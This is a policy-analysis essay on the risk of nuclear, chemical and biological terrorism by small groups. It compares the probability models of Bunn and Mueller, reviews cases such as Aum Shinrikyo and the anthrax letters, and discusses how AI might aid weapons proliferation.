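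Bunn found that none of the known cases seemed to involve a real buyer or to have come close to a sale. Terrorists did not appear to have instigated any of the confirmed thefts. A thief with uranium has to find a buyer who isn't a swindler, a murderer or a police officer, and the buyer has the same worry about the thief. The seizures may understate the risk, though, because they involve only thieves who were caught, and competent thieves with buyers already waiting might have gone undetected.

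Some incidents came closer to terrorism. Attackers raided an American nuclear weapons base in Germany in 1977, although its commander later said that a group planning a theft would have brought a larger force. In 2001 terrorist teams scouted Russian warhead stores. In 2003 a Russian court heard that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client, who has not been clearly identified.

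The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to buy nuclear weapons or material, according to Bunn. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, considers the evidence against al-Qaeda thin. His essay *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the story that al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in about 1993 to one defector, who had stolen $110,000 from the organisation. The uranium was supposedly bogus, and other people said the deal never took place. Osama bin Laden met two Pakistani nuclear scientists in August 2001, but Pakistani intelligence officers described the talks as academic. A computer that al-Qaeda left in Afghanistan recorded a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly for crude chemical work. Al-Qaeda's leaders were probably interested in a bomb, but there is little sign that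 they put much money or effort into getting one.

### Bunn's 29%

Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, built a model to combine evidence of this kind. Informed observers' estimates of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city within a decade had ranged from 1% to 50%. He thought that nobody could calculate the true figure reliably, but that a model would show people which assumptions they disagreed about.

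He imagines two groups with the ambition and some chance of success, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or material. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt follows one of four routes:

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of acquiring | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with insiders' help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
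| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Transfer by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

A group that acquires the material has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it, or 28% for the two together. The rest is multiplication and compounding:

Chance per attempt = 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.056

Chance per year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

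Chance per decade = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

Bunn estimates that one attack would cause $4 trillion in damage, so a 29% chance of an attack per decade means an expected loss of $1.17 trillion per decade. Even a 1% chance per decade would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year. This is his strongest argument, because it justifies spending large sums on prevention even if the 29% estimate is much too high.

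The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. Bunn counted between three and six known attempts in the previous fifteen years, which would give each group a 10 to 20% chance of making an attempt in a given year. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. If there were only the known attempts, his other figures would give a risk of about 11 to 21% per decade. If each attempt had the 20% chance of acquisition he assumed, six attempts would all fail about 26% of the time, so the record doesn't contradict his figure, but it hardly supports it either.

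Bunn also uses the model to compare policies. If better security halved the chance that a theft succeeds, cut the chance of a black-market purchase by 40% and discouraged a fifth of the attempts, the risk would fall from 29% to 14% per decade.

Bunn's counterterrorism example contains an error. He imagines a policy that eliminates a fifth of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%, and he reports that the risk falls to 9.4%. But he applies the 40% cut to 0.034, the yearly chance of an attack, when his model calls for 0.056, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The yearly figure already reflects how infrequent attempts are, so he counts their infrequency twice. The correct chance per attempt is 0.056 × 0.6, or about 0.034, and with 0.48 attempts a year the risk is about 15% per decade. The policy halves the risk instead of cutting it to a third. Bunn's printed figures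 made fighting terrorist groups look clearly better than guarding material, but after the correction the two policies are about equal.

### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller lists twenty barriers to the same task. The group must find poorly guarded uranium, get into the area, corrupt insiders, keep them loyal, and obtain enough genuine material. It must then escape, cross borders, recruit and hide a skilled team, build the device without a serious mistake, smuggle it into the target country and set it off. At any stage, someone could inform on the group for a reward or a neighbour could become suspicious.

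If a group has a 50% chance of passing each of Mueller's twenty barriers, a figure he considers absurdly generous, its chance of passing them all is about one in a million. If its chance at each barrier is one in three, its chance of passing them all is about one in 3.5 billion.

Bunn's estimate of 5.6% is about 59,000 times Mueller's estimate of roughly one in a million, and most of the difference comes from what happens after the theft. Mueller's first five barriers concern getting the uranium. If a group has even odds at each, its chance of passing all five is one in 32, or about 3%, compared with Bunn's 20%. The other fifteen barriers cover the later steps, which Bunn gives a 28% chance of success. At even odds, the chance of passing all fifteen is one in 32,768, and a group would need about a 92% chance at each to match Bunn's figure. Evidence of how often well-organised criminals and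 terrorists manage to hide a long technical project would therefore help show which estimate is closer to the truth.

Mueller's answer also depends on how finely he divides the task. He says he could have made a longer list, and that one of his entries could as easily have been three. Splitting that entry and keeping even odds for each step would have cut his final figure to a quarter of its value, although building a bomb would be no harder. The number of steps does not indicate difficulty unless the chance assigned to each step rises as the steps become smaller.

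The barriers are also not independent. More than half of them concern secrecy or loyalty, and a group that is good at keeping a secret from the police is likely to be good at keeping it from neighbours and smugglers too. Multiplying the chances of passing each barrier gives the correct overall chance only if each figure is for a group that has already passed the earlier barriers. Such a group will usually be more capable than the average group starting out.

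Mueller tried to choose barriers that were effectively independent, and he notes that passing one can make another harder, since a group that recruits only fanatics may end up with poor engineers. He adds that making the odds a thousand times better to allow for dependence would still leave one chance in 3.5 million. But dependence can matter far more than that. If one group in ten had a 90% chance at every barrier and the others had 27%, the average chance at any one barrier would still be about one in three, but a randomly chosen group would have a 1.2% chance of passing all twenty, over 40 million times Mueller's figure. If only one group in ten thousand were that capable, the chance would be about one in 80,000. These groups are hypothetical, and perhaps none so capable exists. The example shows only that Mueller's odds of one in billions depend on assuming that every group has the same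 one-in-three chance at every barrier.

Calculations that assume fewer barriers give less extreme results. Mueller reports that Levi calculated about a 10% chance of success for a group with an 80% chance of passing each of ten barriers, and that Brian Jenkins calculated 12.5% for three barriers with a 50% chance at each. Both figures are higher than Bunn's 5.6%, although Jenkins has long been sceptical about nuclear terrorism. A group might still decide not to commit its money and its best people to a plan with about a 90% chance of failure.

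If each attempt has Bunn's 5.6% chance of success, six attempts in a decade give a 29% chance that at least one succeeds. With Mueller's even odds at each step, a hundred attempts would give only about one chance in 10,000, and a thousand would give about one in 1,000. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but Mueller expects each failure to reveal weaknesses that governments will then repair. Bunn warns that better security may lead terrorists to recruit more people and buy better weapons. He also expects groups to wait for a good opportunity, in which case the attempts they do make would be unusually promising.

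Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object that both models assign fixed probabilities to the decisions of people who can change their plans. After airports installed metal detectors, for instance, hijackings fell but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose. They also argue that the models are circular, because an analyst must already know what terrorists will choose before assigning probabilities to their choices. They call nuclear terrorism a virtual risk, meaning one with so little relevant evidence that any number for it is speculation.

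To show how widely estimates vary, Downes and Hobbs contrast Mueller's one in three billion with a forecast by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, that an attack was more likely than not. They treat both as yearly probabilities, but Mueller's is per attempt and Allison's is per decade. Assuming six attempts per decade, the estimates still differ by a factor of about 300 million. Downes and Hobbs are right that no such figure deserves much trust. They accept that models can help people find where they disagree. Bunn's and Mueller's models do that well, since most of Bunn and Mueller's dispute is about what a group could do in secret after a theft.

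### Two quiet decades

Nobody has detonated a terrorist nuclear bomb in the two decades since Bunn published his model. If the risk really was 29% per decade, the chance of two decades without an attack was 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%. If it was 1%, the chance was about 98%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the higher one this probability:

0.504 ÷ (0.504 + 0.980) = 0.34

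The person's belief in the 29% figure should therefore fall from 50% to about 34%, which lowers their average estimate for the next decade from 15% to between 10 and 11%. Their belief in the 29% figure would fall below 5% only after about nine quiet decades.

Two decades without a nuclear attack by a small group are much stronger evidence against the most alarming forecasts. Mueller reports that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% per year. Graham Allison's 2004 forecast was about an attack on America within ten years. He had given a similar warning in 1995, and in 2006 he repeated the 2004 forecast, still with a ten-year period. The table compares each estimate with a risk of 1% per decade, treating the two as equally likely at the start.

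| Estimate | Risk per decade | Chance of two quiet decades | Belief that should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 89% | about 1% | about 1% |
| Graham Allison, at his minimum | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Bunn | 29% | 50% | 34% |

The two decades without an attack do little to support Mueller's smallest numbers, because such a period would be very likely whether the risk were 1% or one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed the same. Governments spent heavily on securing nuclear material, and American forces badly damaged al-Qaeda, so Bunn's figure might have been right for 2006 and too high by 2016.

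Forecasts over longer periods have the same weakness. According to an NDU Press article (2018), the investor Warren Buffett came to regard nuclear terrorism as virtually inevitable and forbade his companies to insure against it. A 10% yearly risk becomes almost 100% over fifty years, but only if it stays at 10% throughout. At that rate, the chance of no attack in the last twenty years would have been about 12%.

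### Would a government hand over a bomb?

President Bush said in 2001 that rogue states were "clearly the most likely sources" of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for terrorists. This belief was central to the case for invading Iraq, since it implied that the main way to keep such weapons from terrorists was to remove or disarm hostile governments.

In Bunn's model, deliberate transfers by governments contribute very little to the risk. If every attempt to obtain a bomb or nuclear material this way failed, the risk would fall only from 29% to 28% per decade. A government that gave a bomb away would be handing its most powerful weapon to people it couldn't control, and it would probably be destroyed if anyone traced the bomb back to it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States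 unless Saddam Hussein faced imminent defeat or wanted revenge for an invasion. By that assessment, invading Iraq to prevent a transfer would make one more likely.

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, tested the assumption that a sponsor could avoid being identified. They reasoned that a leader who didn't mind retaliation could launch a nuclear attack directly, so using terrorists would be worthwhile only if it concealed who was responsible. Attributing an attack means establishing who carried it out and who supplied the means. Lieber and Press used a decade of incidents in the Global Terrorism Database to measure how often investigators identify the attackers.

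Investigators identified the group responsible more often when attacks were deadlier. They did so for about 40% of the attacks that killed four people or fewer and 73% of those that killed more than a hundred. The rate was 97% for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. This last figure is the most relevant to an attack on America, but it comes from conventional attacks, and no nuclear case exists to check it against.

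Lieber and Press think that tracing the group's sponsor after an attack would be easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one or two sponsors. They wrote in 2013 that Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government would also want to entrust a bomb to a group it knew well, which would make the connection more obvious. Their *International Security* policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that investigators rely mostly on intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies, so they could identify a sponsor even if laboratory analysis of the debris was inconclusive.

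This is good evidence against a deliberate transfer by a government that wants to survive. But the list of possible suppliers could grow if another sponsor of terrorism built a bomb. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, found the argument persuasive but noted that it assumes the material would come from a state. It might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran an illicit network selling nuclear technology.

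The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also accepted Lieber and Press's conclusion but thought it fairly obvious, and considered theft a more realistic danger. The threat of retaliation that can deter a president from giving a bomb away can't stop a theft the president knows nothing about. At most it gives governments another reason to guard their stocks, if they expect to be blamed for stolen material. Theft and the black market account for 95% of successful acquisitions in Bunn's table, so his estimate would barely change even if Lieber and Press were entirely right.

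### Guarding the stocks now

Security at nuclear sites has recently begun to worsen. Roecker writes in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, a 2025 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, that attention to nuclear security is at its lowest in decades. Twenty-two countries have highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and another 24 countries and Taiwan have nuclear facilities. For the first time, NTI's index of nuclear security conditions showed a decline in the countries with the greatest responsibility for guarding nuclear material. Stocks of separated plutonium had grown, governments had become less open about their precautions, and violence and instability had increased.

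Scott Roecker also describes groups that hope to hasten the collapse of society and have taken an interest in nuclear weapons. One of them, the now-disbanded Atomwaffen Division, wanted such weapons, but police arrested members over a plan to sabotage a nuclear power station in Florida, which would not have required a nuclear weapon. The case of Ethan Melzer, an American soldier, is more relevant to theft. Melzer joined the army to advance the aims of an extremist group and gave it secret details of a base in Turkey he was about to move to, so that others could attack his unit. The base reportedly held American nuclear weapons. Nothing suggests that Melzer could have stolen one, but he had the kind of access that makes insiders so important in Bunn's model.

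Roecker points to the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 as a sign of growing sophistication. Hamas planned the attack for years and still achieved surprise, which is some evidence against Mueller's assumption that a long conspiracy would probably be discovered. But Hamas governed territory and had Iranian support, which a small group in the strict sense lacks.

More than two dozen countries without nuclear power stations are now considering them. New reactors don't necessarily make theft easier, but some advanced designs would use plutonium fuels. These would put weapons-usable material in more places, so thieves could have more targets even if no other country decided to build a bomb.

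### Can AI hide a nuclear programme?

Roecker warns that artificial intelligence could help attackers plan assaults on nuclear facilities and learn how to build a device, but he gives no measurements. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025) present a mathematical model of the related danger that a government could use AI to hide a weapons programme. Language models might supply some of the tacit knowledge such programmes need, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put in writing. Computer simulation and 3D printing could make a programme smaller and less conspicuous.

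AI can also help inspectors search satellite images, spot suspicious purchases and distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes. Allison and Herzog expect detection to improve more slowly, because companies have commercial reasons to improve general-purpose AI constantly, while governments tend to improve monitoring only after a crisis. For example, the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers after the 1991 discovery that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme.

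The model scores the ability to detect a secret programme and the ability to hide one on an arbitrary scale. Detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, while the ability to hide starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve. When the scores are equal, inspectors have roughly an even chance of finding a secret programme. The ability to hide cannot exceed 120, because even a perfect design assistant could not remove the need for materials and industrial equipment. Allison and Herzog assume that governments start one secret programme every twenty years, roughly the rate at which investigators have uncovered them since 1991.

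The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. The larger upgrades are three big improvements in detection, starting in the first year. The temptation columns are calculated on the assumption that more governments will attempt a programme once hiding one becomes much easier.

| Time for the ability to hide to double | Ordinary upgrades | Larger upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, with temptation | Larger upgrades, with temptation |
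|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Investing early in detection works very well if methods of hiding programmes improve slowly, but hardly at all if they improve very fast. The 76% figure depends mostly on the assumption about temptation. If one new programme began every twenty years, the risk could not exceed about 36% per decade even if almost every programme escaped notice, but Allison and Herzog let that rate rise as much as fourfold. They present the numbers as illustrations, not predictions.

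Allison and Herzog took the seven-month doubling time from the progress of AI, so the fastest case is plausible as a description of what AI can do. It is much less certain that the ability to hide a uranium plant improves as fast as the ability to write software. They discuss an objection from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who expects governments to struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads more easily than specialised machinery and that most countries already have people who can use it.

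The model covers governments that can produce fissile material, so none of these figures is the chance that a small group will get a bomb. AI does not give a few people the means to produce that material. If AI helps more states get weapons, the most direct effect on small groups would be the one Sagan feared. Every secret programme that succeeds creates another stock for someone to steal or sell, probably under guards with little experience.

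AI could also help a group that already has nuclear material. In Bunn's model, doubling the chance of turning the material into a working bomb, from 40% to 80%, would raise the risk from 29% to about 51% per decade. Halving the chance of acquiring the material would bring the risk back to 29%, because the model multiplies the two chances.

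## Why have small groups killed so few people with chemical and biological weapons?

No small group is known to have had a nuclear weapon, but several have made chemical or biological ones, and a few have used them. These attacks have killed far fewer people than the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" suggests. Peter Bergen, a terrorism researcher at the American think tank New America, reviewed the record in *CTC Sentinel* (2026) and found that the weapons terrorists had managed to make since 2001 were all crude and not very deadly.

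If chemical and biological weapons are too difficult to make and use without a government's resources, the next group that tries will probably fail too. But if past groups failed because they were badly run or because the police stopped them in time, a more capable group might succeed.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group yet discovered, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Shoko Asahara founded the cult as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It recruited scientists, and its followers gave it hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1990 it spent millions campaigning in a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara had taught that his followers would survive a coming apocalypse, and after this humiliating defeat he seems to have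 decided to bring the apocalypse about himself.

Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax. Its targets included Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and the areas around two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, these attacks didn't harm anyone. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous form of either agent. Asahara's explanation was that the Americans had exaggerated bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time on it.

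The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin, killed people with it on several occasions, and released it in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured. *Aum Shinrikyo*, the Council on Foreign Relations' profile of the cult, reports twelve deaths and says that about 6,000 people sought medical attention, a number that may include people who were frightened but unhurt. By Zanders's figures, the attack injured more than 400 people for each one it killed.

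### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted at least seven letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (Mauroni, 2026) reports that 22 people fell ill. Five died, six survived the more dangerous form of the disease, which affects the lungs, and eleven had the milder form, which affects the skin.

The letters praised Allah and wished death to America, and many people suspected al-Qaeda. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the American government, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

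If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he had years of experience with anthrax and access to a secure government laboratory. Aum had neither. Bleek knows of only these two attempts by non-state actors to make and release a biological weapon of this kind, and only the one that drew on a government's laboratory hurt anyone. Ivins would hardly count as a small group in the strict sense, because his skill and materials came from the state he attacked.

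### Chlorine, mustard and ricin

Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of bombs containing chlorine between late 2006 and mid-2007, but ordinary bombs would apparently have killed about as many people. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the victims were dying in the blasts, "but fortunately nobody is dying from chlorine".

The branch later became Islamic State, which used chlorine devices dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made a much weaker version of the mustard agent that armies used as a chemical weapon in the First World War. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's, so it was closer to a government than to a small group. Its poor results suggest that money and territory were not enough to make effective chemical weapons, although it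 was also fighting several armies at the time.

Other militants tried to make the poison ricin. Bergen describes a man linked to al-Qaeda in Britain in 2003, a supporter of Islamic State in Cologne in 2018, and a doctor whom Indian police arrested in Gujarat in 2025. Bergen writes that terrorists' ricin weapons are almost invariably "duds". But none of the three used one, so their cases are better evidence of police work than of how well the weapon would have worked.

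### One man with a rifle

Bergen compares the anthrax letters with the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, where Omar Mateen killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons. Mateen had no training from any terrorist group, yet he killed about ten times as many people as Ivins, one of the country's leading experts on biological weapons.

| Attack | Attackers | Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
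| Tokyo underground, 1995 | A cult with scientists and large funds | Sarin | 13 |
| Letters in the United States, 2001 | A government scientist, according to the FBI | Anthrax | 5 |
| Orlando nightclub, 2016 | One man | Semi-automatic weapons | 49 |
| Manhattan, 2017 | One man | Vehicle | 8 |
| New Orleans, 2025 | One man | Truck | 14 |

The driver in New Orleans killed about as many people as Aum did in Tokyo, and his attack took little skill or preparation.

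The comparison has two weaknesses. Orlando was the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since 2001, so it is an extreme example of a shooting, while the anthrax letters are the only case of their kind. Also, Mateen opened fire on a crowd, but the person who sent the letters may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, and the FBI suspected that Ivins hoped to revive interest in his work on an anthrax vaccine.

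The worst biological attack could do far more harm than the worst shooting. A gunman can kill only the people within range until the police stop him. An epidemic has no such limit, though no small group has yet started one. If the harm from biological attacks has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events would account for most of it, the average harm from a few small attacks will be far below the expected harm.

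Death counts also omit most of these attacks' effects on the countries concerned. Bergen calls Aum's arsenal "weapons of mass disruption". After the anthrax letters, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit, and partly because of the letters, Bush's government came to believe that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction on American soil. The letters killed five people, which was enough by Jenkins's old standard that terrorists want an audience more than they want deaths.

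### Skill that nobody can write down

The best-known explanation for these low tolls is that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that, contrary to common belief, knowledge of these weapons does not pass easily from one person to another. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably, so a worker needs judgement that comes from practice, usually beside someone who already has it.

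The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is the material, but for a biological weapon the bigger obstacle is knowledge, according to George Mason University (2024), where Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley teaches. Even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biology, it says, doesn't easily turn into skill with weapons. Bill Joy feared in 2000 that knowledge alone would be enough for mass destruction. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply, in effect, is that the knowledge that matters spreads slowly because it belongs to people and teams.

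Aum's record fits this well. With the same money and leader, the cult failed completely to make biological weapons but succeeded in making sarin. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who led a long study of the cult, said when he presented it that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". Danzig thought that trained chemists could rely much more on written instructions.

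But haste explains the low death toll of Aum's sarin attack better than a shortage of tacit knowledge does. Aum expected a police raid within days and rushed the attack to head it off. With more time, it might have killed more people.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, dispute the explanation. They work with SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent pandemics, and they and their co-authors have about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for any practical skill an experiment requires, from basic technique to rare expertise. If an attacker needs only basic technique, a shortage of experts offers little protection, because a great many people learn it. The disagreement is about how much skill an attack would take, and Aum's case can't settle it because the cult made mistakes in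 elementary tasks as well as difficult ones.

### States had trouble too

Some of the best evidence that these weapons are difficult to develop comes from government programmes. The Soviet programme employed thousands of people for decades, did not have to hide from the police and could test its weapons. The American programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, also had ample money and good scientists. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, studies of both show that having the right information and expertise did not guarantee a working weapon. For a later book, she interviewed former weapons scientists from both countries and found that programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much governments invested.

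Ben Ouagrham-Gormley titles her chapter on the American programme "Scientific Progress, Operational Failure" and her chapter on the Soviet one "Failed Integration". The Soviet government had thousands of specialists but spread the work over many institutes and factories. Its secrecy made it hard for people in one place to learn from people in another, so having that many specialists helped less than it might have.

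This supports only a limited conclusion, because governments wanted weapons that soldiers could store, transport and use predictably in war, a much higher standard than a terrorist would need to meet. The Soviet programme also produced deadly material. In 1979 anthrax accidentally escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, more than ten times as many as the American letters did. The gap between states and small groups is wider still for chemical weapons. In 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in a single attack.

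Chemical and biological weapons can kill on a large scale, but small groups have lacked some combination of the skill, equipment, time and organisation that governments could eventually assemble, at great cost and with many failures.

### Secrecy, obedience and haste

Aum also wasted much of what it had. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is based on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The Japanese authorities had apparently never questioned them in detail about biological weapons, because the chemical attacks, not the biological ones, had killed people. A second edition (Danzig and six co-authors, 2012) added further analysis.

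Marshall and Juelich (2026), writing in *War on the Rocks*, use those interviews to argue that the cult's structure made it even harder to develop weapons. Secrecy kept people with useful knowledge away from the work. Asahara and his lieutenants made technical decisions they did not understand, and nobody could easily overrule them. Members also competed for his favour, which tempted them to declare a weapon ready before anyone had properly tested it. Once, Asahara refused to wait two months for commercial equipment and ordered his followers to build their own, which repeatedly broke down.

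His ambitions were also scattered. Members visited an archive in Serbia to study earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb. Bleek concludes that Aum failed as much because of bungling as because of the difficulty of biological weapons.

Some of these faults were peculiar to Aum, and a more sensible leader could have avoided them. Others come from building such a weapon in secret. Anyone who does so has to limit who knows about it, cannot openly ask experts for help and has to worry about every purchase. Bringing in more people adds skills, but any of them might reveal the plan. A lone attacker avoids this problem but needs all the skills himself, as Ivins may have had after a career in a government laboratory.

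### Most killers choose something simpler

Many groups may never have tried hard, because ordinary weapons suited them better. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, whom Bergen cites, observe that terrorists favour accessible and reliable technologies. One reason for this caution, according to Subrahmanian (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, is that a failed operation can destroy a group. A gun nearly always works, while a group that spends two years failing to make a poison also loses some of its best people and perhaps its secrecy.

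Preference alone can't explain the low death toll, because some groups wanted these weapons very much. Aum kept trying through years of failure. Harmouch (2026) finds that al-Qaeda's interest has lasted nearly three decades and that its recent publications still express a determination to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The group has regarded them both as weapons to use and as a way to offset the West's greater strength.

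If biological attacks are rare because most violent groups choose not to attempt them, their rarity does not show that an attempt would fail. This restraint would also weaken if the weapons became more reliable, because some groups now avoid them for practical reasons.

### What the police stopped, and what they missed

In the autumn of 1990 Japanese police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud over a purchase of land, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant there. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not seriously resume the biological work until 1992, so the fraud case delayed that work by more than a year.

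American forces did the same kind of damage deliberately in Iraq, where they tracked down stolen chlorine and killed or captured many of the people building the bombs. Death tolls have therefore been low partly because governments intervened, and to that extent they would rise if governments became less watchful. Nobody can say how much governments have contributed, because a plot that the police break up early leaves no evidence of how it would have ended.

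### Does past failure predict future failure?

Marshall and Juelich argue that Aum's failure to make a biological weapon doesn't show that every terrorist group would fail, because the cult had the wrong experts. They report that police and security specialists often take comfort from Aum, reasoning that if a rich cult with scientists and no scruples couldn't make such a weapon, no terrorist group can. Seiichi Endo, who ran the cult's biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and begun a doctorate on viruses, but the cult worked mainly with bacteria and their toxins. He gave important tasks to people with no biological training. A weapons programme also needs engineers and other specialists, so a group that "had biologists" may still have lacked the people it needed.

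Al-Qaeda made a similar mistake in hoping that hiring a specialist would be the quickest, safest and cheapest way to get a biological weapon. The microbiologist it found, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, complained that he lacked money, staff and time, and he was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself.

Bergen and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had been to university and that every mastermind had a degree. Engineering was the most popular subject. Terrorist groups have therefore not been short of educated people, but an engineer who can build a bomb may not have the skills to work in a biology laboratory.

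Marshall and Juelich are right that a badly run attempt is a poor guide to how a well-run one would go. Aum probably never got hold of a dangerous agent, so its experience is weak evidence about how hard the later stages would have been for a group that had one. Marshall and Juelich also fear that AI could supply the specialist advice and good organisation that Aum lacked.

But their explanation also gives some reason for comfort. A group that avoided Aum's mistakes would need the right specialists, leaders who listen to them, honest testing, patience and good security, all at once. Bleek considers the cult's failure overdetermined, meaning that several of its problems would each have been enough to defeat it, so correcting only one would not have helped. Even the Soviet government, which had far better specialists than any terrorist group, struggled to make them work together.

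The cases are too few to settle the matter statistically. The table shows how likely it is that every serious attempt so far would have failed to kill thousands of people, assuming each had the same chance of doing so. The first column of results includes only Aum's biological programme and the anthrax letters. The second adds Aum's chemical programme, al-Qaeda's biological project, the chlorine bombs, Islamic State's chemical weapons and the three ricin plots, for a total of nine attempts.

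| Chance that one attempt kills thousands | Chance that two attempts all fall short | Chance that nine attempts all fall short |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 64% | 13% |
| 10% | 81% | 39% |
| 1% | 98% | 91% |

Two cases are far too few to show how often such attacks would succeed. Nine make it very unlikely that they usually succeed, but are compatible with a 10% chance of success. There has been about one attempt every four years over the past 35 years. If that rate continued, a 10% chance would mean one attack with thousands of deaths about every forty years. The nine efforts also differ greatly. A chlorine bomb in an Iraqi street had no realistic chance of killing thousands, so its failure to do so is no evidence about an engineered virus.

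The low death toll probably owes more to the rarity of attempts than to their failure. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* That rate gives about 250,000 over 25 years, and in the same period the United States has had one deadly biological attack. People with the skill to carry out such an attack almost never want to, which fits Amodei's suggestion that ability and motive are negatively correlated.

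Experts disagree about how to act on this record. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios dominate policy. Bergen agrees that politicians exaggerated the danger after 2001, but he thinks AI and synthetic biology (the design and construction of new organisms) have made it real. He repeats the economist Thomas Schelling's warning against "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

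A group can also learn from failure, as long as it survives. Aum turned from biological to chemical weapons because its biological attacks had achieved nothing, and its chemical attacks killed people. It had given plenty of warning before those deaths. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, where members were trying to spread anthrax. The police took samples but did not have them tested until after the attack on the underground.

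## How does the harm done by small groups compare with the harm done by armies?

In 2025, wars killed about 27 times as many people as terrorists did. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), an annual survey from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports about 153,000 deaths that year from fighting that involved at least one government. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026) recorded 5,582 deaths from terrorism. Terrorists killed about 159,000 people between 2007 and 2025, slightly more than war killed in 2025 alone.

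Armies look far more dangerous than small groups by the simplest measure, deaths in a typical year, although the two figures overlap and neither separates deaths caused by small groups from deaths caused by armies.

### What the figures count

The war figure comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research programme whose data PRIO analyses. According to Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026), it covers conflicts between two armed groups, at least one of them a state, that kill at least 25 people in a year. The count includes soldiers and civilians who die in the fighting, but not deaths from the hunger and disease that wars bring.

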